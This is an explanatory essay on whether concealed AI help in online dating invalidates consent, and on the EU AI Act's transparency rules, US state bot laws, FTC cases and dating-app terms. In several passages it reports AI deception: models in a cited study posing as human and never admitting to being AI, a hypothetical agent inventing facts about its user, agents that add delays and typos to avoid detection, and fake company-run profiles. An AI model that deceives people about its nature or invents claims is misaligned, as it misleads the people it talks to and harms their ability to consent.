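Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, takes the strict position that a person's consent to sex isn't valid if the other person has deceived them about a deal-breaker. A *deal-breaker* is a feature of a sexual encounter, including a fact about the other person, that makes someone unwilling to go ahead, all things considered. Dougherty argues that since sex without valid consent is seriously wrong, deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong too, whether the lie is about being married or liking animals.

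Dougherty compares consenting to sex because of a lie to letting someone's dog into his flat. The owner knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him that hers is a Great Dane. He has agreed to let in a dog, but not her Chihuahua. Many people would reply that only lies about important matters, such as who someone is, can undermine consent to sex. Dougherty answers that each person decides what matters in their own sex life, so nobody else can dismiss their reasons as trivial.

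Hidden AI help isn't always material, even on this view. Dougherty excuses someone who pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation, if the truth would make no difference by the time they have sex. The case is similar if Ana sends Ben an AI-written opener and they then have three dinners together, because Ben has had time to find out what she is like. But if they sleep together on the first date after a month of intimate messages, Ben might have refused had he known that a chatbot wrote her side. If he would have, and Ana hid this because she thought it might put him off, Dougherty's argument implies that his consent wasn't valid.

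Ana might reply that she never claimed to have written the messages. Dougherty points out that silence can also deceive when people have certain expectations. If Ben assumes that people write their own intimate messages, Ana encourages a false belief by sending a chatbot's words under her name. If AI help becomes so common that he stops assuming this, her silence will mislead him less. But if she knew he still assumed it, the fact that AI help is common wouldn't excuse her, because the deception could still harm him.

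Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, objects that Dougherty's reasoning would apply to every kind of consent. Suppose Ana pretends to love a dull birthday present from her sister, who would otherwise have refused to let her into the house. By that reasoning, Ana would be in the house without her sister's valid consent, which seems far too harsh. Jubb argues that deception helps smooth social relations and that some deceptions are more serious than others.

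*Not What I Agreed To* (Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa, 2021) explains the difference in another way, arguing that a deceived person's consent can be valid but not cover what happened. Conventions about what an agreement means help to separate secretly removing a condom, which the other person didn't agree to, from telling a white lie. Agreeing to sleep with Ana doesn't ordinarily mean agreeing only if she wrote her own texts, so on this view Ben's consent would probably still cover what happened.

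*Deception and Consent*, Dougherty's survey of the debate, describes a more moderate proposal by Lazenby and Gabriel that deception undermines consent only when it breaks a duty to tell the other person something. People may have to volunteer some facts, such as a sexually transmitted infection, and disclose others only if asked. Ana seems to have no duty to tell Ben about ordinary drafting help unless he asks. But if he has told her that he is falling for her because of how she writes, she should tell him about the chatbot before they sleep together, even if he doesn't ask.

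An autonomous agent could deceive Ben without Ana knowing. It might tell him that she wants children, which is essential to him, when she doesn't. Dougherty's survey distinguishes theories about what a person must know in order to consent from theories about whether the other person did their duty. Under the first kind, Ben's consent could be invalid even if Ana was blameless, because he is equally mistaken whether she or her agent made up the claim. Under the second, the question would be whether she should have checked what the agent had told him. She probably should have, since she let it speak for her and he couldn't tell which claims she had approved.

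Dougherty's survey leaves aside agreements that create obligations, such as promises, but AI help can be material to those too. Suppose Kia stays with Jamie because the apology convinced her that Jamie finally understood what went wrong. If that understanding was only in the chatbot's text, Kia has stayed because she believed in a change that didn't happen. If Jamie came to understand it while working through the drafts, she may still resent not being told about the chatbot, but her belief about Jamie would be correct.

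## What law and platform rules require

The law may not require Ana to tell Ben that a chatbot wrote her messages, even if she ought to. In the EU and the US, disclosure rules apply mainly to the companies that make or run AI systems, and rarely to a private person who uses one for dating. What Ben has a right to know depends on whether Ana sent him an AI draft herself, let an agent write to him, or was not involved because the message came from the dating company's own AI.

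### When Ana sends a draft

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the Act's transparency rules, has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

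The Act distinguishes *providers*, who put AI systems on the market or into service under their own name, from *deployers*, who use those systems under their own authority. If a system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. OpenAI therefore has to make sure that Ana knows ChatGPT is an AI. It doesn't have to tell Ben, because he never interacts with ChatGPT. The European Commission excludes AI output that another person passes on from this requirement, and gives the example of customer service staff who use AI to help them communicate.

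Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act doesn't cover an AI draft that a person reviews before sending, but the review has to be real. When a product mixes human and AI replies, the company must disclose the AI ones unless a human has "properly reviewed" them and sent them as the main correspondent. Giving someone the chance to step in isn't enough. If a dating assistant sent each draft after ten seconds unless the user stopped it, the recipient would probably have a right to be told that AI was involved. The answer is less clear if the user taps "send" on fifty drafts without reading them. The number of edits wouldn't show whether the review was real, since someone can read a draft carefully and change nothing.

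Ana has no duty of her own under Article 50. Deployers must label deep fakes and AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, but a dinner invitation is neither. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties, including those who post deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity. Under the AI Act alone, Ana could put a realistic AI-generated photo of herself on her profile without a label, but a professional who made the photo for her profile would have to label it. A professional ghostwriter who reviewed AI drafts and sent them to Ben in Ana's name would not have to tell him about the AI.

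Ben might still be able to find out that a chatbot rewrote Ana's message about the canal. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form and to give people who may see the text a way to detect the mark. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The rule should cover the chatbot's rewrite because it changed both the style and the meaning of Ana's message. Grammar correction and translation are exempt. So is assistive technology that only converts a disabled person's own input without altering its meaning, though a tool that expands two typed words into a paragraph may add too much to qualify.

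The mark will rarely help Ben. The rule doesn't require a visible label, so he would have to become suspicious and run the message through a detector. A mark in a file's metadata disappears when Ana pastes the text into a dating app. Providers can also watermark the wording itself by making the model favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect, but a 30-word invitation is too short to show much of a pattern. The Act requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible.

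If Ana and Ben live in San Francisco instead, Ben has even less protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices only if they are in or affect commerce, so it can't act on a private invitation. It could try to hold the maker of a drafting app responsible for supplying the means of deception. In 2024 it used that theory against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed fake reviews, but the agency set the order aside in December 2025. The FTC would have a harder case against an app that helps people write to their dates, because its users are mostly telling the truth and selling nothing.

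### When an agent writes to Ben

EU law gives Ben much more protection if Ana's agent writes to him directly. According to the European Commission, providers must design agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If a provider doesn't know in advance whether its agent will deal with people other than its user, it should build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. In Vienna, Ben should therefore receive something like "I'm an AI agent writing for Ana" in the first message at the latest. He could then refuse to deal with the agent, although it doesn't have to ask for his consent.

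The notice "Ana's assistant here" would not be enough, because the European Commission considers vague references to an "assistant" insufficient by themselves. The same applies to notices that appear only in the terms and conditions. One prominent notice is usually enough, but people who may form an emotional attachment are likely to need reminders. The agent must also disclose what it is when someone asks. When Gressel and colleagues told models to pose as humans, the models did not do this in any of 300 replies, so a company that sold such an agent in the EU today would be breaking the rule.

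A provider can leave out the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where an average person would have almost no doubt, and says that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one. Even a site built for agents, such as MoltMatch, might not qualify if its profiles have photos of real people. The duty to inform also doesn't apply when two agents exchange data that no person is meant to see. If Ben reads the transcript of his agent's chat with Ana's, the providers can no longer rely on that exemption to leave the text unmarked.

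Who must comply is less clear when Ana runs an open-source agent like OpenClaw. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but not to free, open-source components that aren't AI systems themselves. OpenClaw's developer could argue that he supplied only a component and that Ana made it into a system by connecting it to a language model and her accounts. The exemption for personal use covers only deployers' duties, so it might not protect her if she counted as the provider of her own agent. Treating her as the provider would put a company's obligations on a hobbyist, which lawmakers probably did not intend, but otherwise nobody may be responsible for telling Ben that he is talking to an AI.

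With a commercial agent, the duty clearly stays with the company. Ana does not break Article 50 if she tells the agent to pose as her. But the provider must make sure that people are informed whoever uses its system, so letting her switch the notice off would be a legal risk. Ben can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but only if he finds out about the agent. The authority can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

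California has had a law on undisclosed bots since 2019, but it was not written for courtship. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate with someone in California online if all of these conditions are met:

- The person using the bot intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
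- The aim is to "incentivize a purchase or sale of goods or services" or to influence a vote.

Ana's agent might meet the first two conditions, but it doesn't meet the third, because she wants Ben to come to dinner, not to buy something or vote for her. A romance scammer's bot that sold fake investments could meet all three. The account also has to count as a bot. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the law's definition of a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. If Ana writes half the messages herself, her account probably doesn't fit that definition.

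California's AB 410, *Bots* (2025), would have closed most of this gap. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* explains that the bill would have extended the disclosure duty to anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously with another person. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bot would have had to identify itself before interacting and answer truthfully if asked whether it was a bot. That would have covered Ana's agent and put the duty on her as well. A committee held the bill in August 2025. In September 2026, the official summary of another California bill still described the ban on misleading bots in its old form.

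Newer state laws cover companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, requires a clear notice if "a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot" would be misled into thinking it was human. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

Ben could try to use this law against the company behind Ana's agent, but a court would probably find that an agent meant to get Ana a date is not a companion for him. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet "a user's social needs", and the agent's user is Ana. In Ben's favor, the notice is for the person interacting with the chatbot, even if that person is not its customer, and an agent that flirts with him for weeks can sustain a relationship. His argument is stronger if the agent runs on a general chatbot that can also keep people company.

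Eleven other states have passed similar laws, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Like California's, the laws in New York and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine will take effect in 2027. More may follow, since Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states that year. A federal bill, H.R. 7757, would require chatbots to tell users that they are machines, according to IBTimes UK's *New Law Could Force AI Chatbots To Admit They're Not Human*. Most of this legislation is designed to protect the person who opened the chatbot, especially a child, rather than someone like Ben, who opened a dating app and thought he was writing to Ana.

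### When the dating company's AI writes

The rules are strictest when a dating company's own AI writes to members. A company that offers a matchmaker like Bumble's Bee under its own name is the provider, so Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires it to tell members that they are talking to an AI. The article doesn't cover a feature that only selects profiles, which is a recommender system. EU consumer law also requires a company to disclose the essential characteristics of a service before a customer signs a contract, and the European Commission notes that AI may be one of them.

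In the US, the FTC brought cases against dating services over fake messages long before chatbots could write convincing ones. In 2014 it took its first action against an online dating service, JDI Dating, an English company that ran 18 dating sites. New members with free profiles soon got messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby, but had to buy a membership to reply. The FTC alleged that most of these messages came from computer-generated profiles, which the company called "Virtual Cupids". The only sign of this was a small "VC" symbol on the profile, which members were unlikely to notice or understand. JDI Dating agreed to pay $616,165 and to stop misrepresenting who was writing.

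In 2016 the FTC and several states brought a similar case against Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs. They alleged that its operators had used fake profiles of women, known as "engager profiles", to persuade men to buy memberships. The company paid $1.6 million to settle this and other charges, including poor security before its 2015 data breach. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against NGL, an anonymous messaging app. NGL had sent users computer-generated messages that looked as if they came from people they knew, then sold them hints about the sender.

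These cases ended in settlements, so they don't set binding precedents. But the legal theory applies whether a person, a script or a language model wrote the message, as long as the company made customers believe that a real person was interested in them and that belief could affect what they bought. A dating company whose AI wrote to Ben as "Sophie, 29" to make him subscribe would be doing what JDI Dating did. A tiny AI icon on Sophie's profile would disclose this no better than the "VC" symbol did.

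The case is less clear when the AI writes on behalf of a real member. Suppose Ana switches on a platform's agent, and the platform tells Ben that she has sent him a message, which he must pay to read. Ana exists and may like him, so the message isn't fake as Sophie's would be. But if the agent wrote to 200 men and Ana hasn't looked at Ben's profile, he would be paying in the mistaken belief that she had taken an interest in him. The FTC could plausibly treat that as deceptive, and the company would be much safer if it told Ben that an agent had chosen him.

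Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for content that other people supply, but it is much less likely to protect a company from claims about messages that its own AI wrote. In 2019 the FTC sued Match over emails that told non-subscribers someone was interested in them, when Match had already flagged the interested accounts as likely frauds. A federal judge dismissed the claims about these emails under Section 230 in 2022. Match's $14 million settlement in 2025 concerned other practices.

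California's bot law could apply to Sophie, since she would be trying to sell a subscription, although Akin Gump notes an exemption for service providers of online platforms. Maine has a disclosure law for chatbots that engage in trade and commerce with consumers, according to MultiState. The companion chatbot laws might cover an AI matchmaker that chats with members for months. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546*, which takes effect in 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from rewarding users to keep them engaged for longer, or from making them feel guilty when they want to leave. These are some of the ways a provider might profit from continued use.

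California's newest chatbot disclosure law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), will probably do little for daters. It forbids businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from passing off customer service chatbots as human. Match Group is large enough to qualify, but the law's definition of "services" excludes those that offer a free option with paid upgrades, as most big dating apps do. Sophie also wouldn't obviously count as customer service.

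All of these laws concern either what people know about the AI or a few specific tactics. A matchmaker could identify itself as an AI and still put its own revenue first. To prevent that, lawmakers would need something closer to a duty of loyalty.

### Laws aimed at dating apps

Lawmakers have paid more attention to scams and violence on dating apps than to AI-written messages. A new US law requires dating apps to notify users if someone they have been talking to is banned for fraud (Shiel, 2026, *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams*). The Romance Scam Prevention Act had the same central requirement when it was introduced in the Senate (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2025, *Blackburn Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Protect Senior Citizens from Dating App Scams*).

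The law could help victims of the AI-assisted romance scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, because its notice reaches people after they have left the app. According to the Office of Rep. Valadao, people who meet online often move their conversation to another service and don't learn that the app has removed the other person. But the notice depends on a ban for fraud, so Ben wouldn't get one just because Ana used an agent.

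California considered broader rules for dating apps in 2026. As introduced, SB 957 would have required apps to adopt a safety policy and report on it every year (Office of Sen. Sasha Renée Pérez, *Senator Pérez introduces legislation to make online dating safer*). Legislators then replaced the bill's contents, and it became law in September as a measure on civil detention facilities (CalMatters, *SB 957*, 2026). Another bill would have required a criminal background check for every Californian who registered with a dating service, but its author cancelled its first hearing in April (CalMatters, 2026). Neither proposal was mainly about AI, and a background check on Ana wouldn't tell Ben who wrote her messages.

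### What the apps' own rules forbid

Dating companies can impose their own rules on members even where the law doesn't require disclosure. Match Group owns both Tinder and Hinge, so their 2025 terms are very similar. Both forbid members to use bots or other automated tools, connect unapproved outside apps to the service, or impersonate anyone. Grindr's terms have similar bans on automation and impersonation. Bumble's community guidelines come closest to describing Ana's agent, because they forbid members to use automation or scripts to influence matches and conversations. Since 2024, Bumble has also let members report profiles that use AI-generated photos or videos.

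An agent that logs in with Ana's password, swipes and sends messages would break the rules of all four apps, even if it told Ben it was an AI. EU law requires the agent's provider to make it identify itself, but doing so would give the dating company a reason to ban Ana. Agents that disclose what they are would therefore be easier to remove than those that don't. A dating company could avoid this conflict by giving agents an approved way to connect, on condition that they identify themselves and respect each recipient's setting.

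Rules against automation and impersonation are a poor fit for messages that an AI drafts and a person sends. When Ana pastes in a message from ChatGPT and sends it under her own name, she isn't automating anything or impersonating anyone. Impersonation rules are meant for cases like "June Wu" on MoltMatch, whereas Ana has consented to the use of her own name and photos. Ben may be misled about how well Ana writes, but a ban on impersonation doesn't clearly protect him from that.

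Dating companies mostly discourage AI-drafted messages through advice and design. Hinge advises against copying and pasting, and Bumble says it won't encourage AI-generated messages, but neither statement is a rule that a user could ask the company to enforce.

### When the AI runs outside the app

A dating company can enforce its rules only against what it can detect. It may notice an agent that swipes hundreds of times a minute or answers within two seconds at four in the morning. An agent is harder to detect if it waits before replying and adds typos, as the one in Gressel and colleagues' experiment did. A message that a chatbot drafts and a person sends is harder still to detect. The app might register that a user pasted some text, but the user could have copied it from their own notes. If the user retypes the chatbot's message, the app detects only typing.

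Software that detects AI writing would wrongly flag many people. Suppose agents run 5% of accounts, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 accounts, it would flag 45 run by agents and about 48 run by people, so slightly more than half of the flags would be wrong. In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally requires platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account, and all but small platforms must also let members appeal. A detector's result alone would be a poor reason. A company also loses revenue when it bans a paying member.

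Tinder's terms of service bind Ana, not the company that makes her chatbot, so Tinder can close her account but cannot make OpenAI label a draft. Once she and Ben move to WhatsApp, Tinder can no longer see the conversation. The EU's disclosure duty is more useful there because it applies to the agent on any platform. But the authorities can enforce it most easily against large companies with a product on the European market. They would struggle to enforce it against an anonymous developer whose code Ana downloaded, or to learn about an agent that never discloses that it is an AI.

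The table shows what these rules require as of December 2026. General laws on fraud, harassment and data protection apply as well.

| Case | EU | US federal law | US state law | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana sends an AI draft she has reviewed | Nobody has to tell Ben. The chatbot's provider must mark the text for software to detect, with exceptions for minor edits and translation. | No duty to tell Ben | California's bot law doesn't apply, because Ana sends the message and isn't selling anything. | No clear ban. Hinge advises against copying and pasting. |
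| Ana's agent chats with Ben | The agent's provider must make it disclose that it is an AI and acts for Ana. Ana has no duty as a private user. | No general duty to disclose the agent | California's bot law covers only sales and votes. Companion chatbot laws probably don't protect Ben. | All four apps restrict automation, but a careful agent is hard to detect. |
| The dating company's AI writes to Ben | The company must tell Ben it is an AI, unless that is obvious. | The company may not deceive Ben into paying by inventing an interested member. | California's bot law may apply if a hidden bot sells subscriptions. Companion chatbot laws may cover AI matchmakers. | The bans on bots apply to members, not to the company's own AI. |
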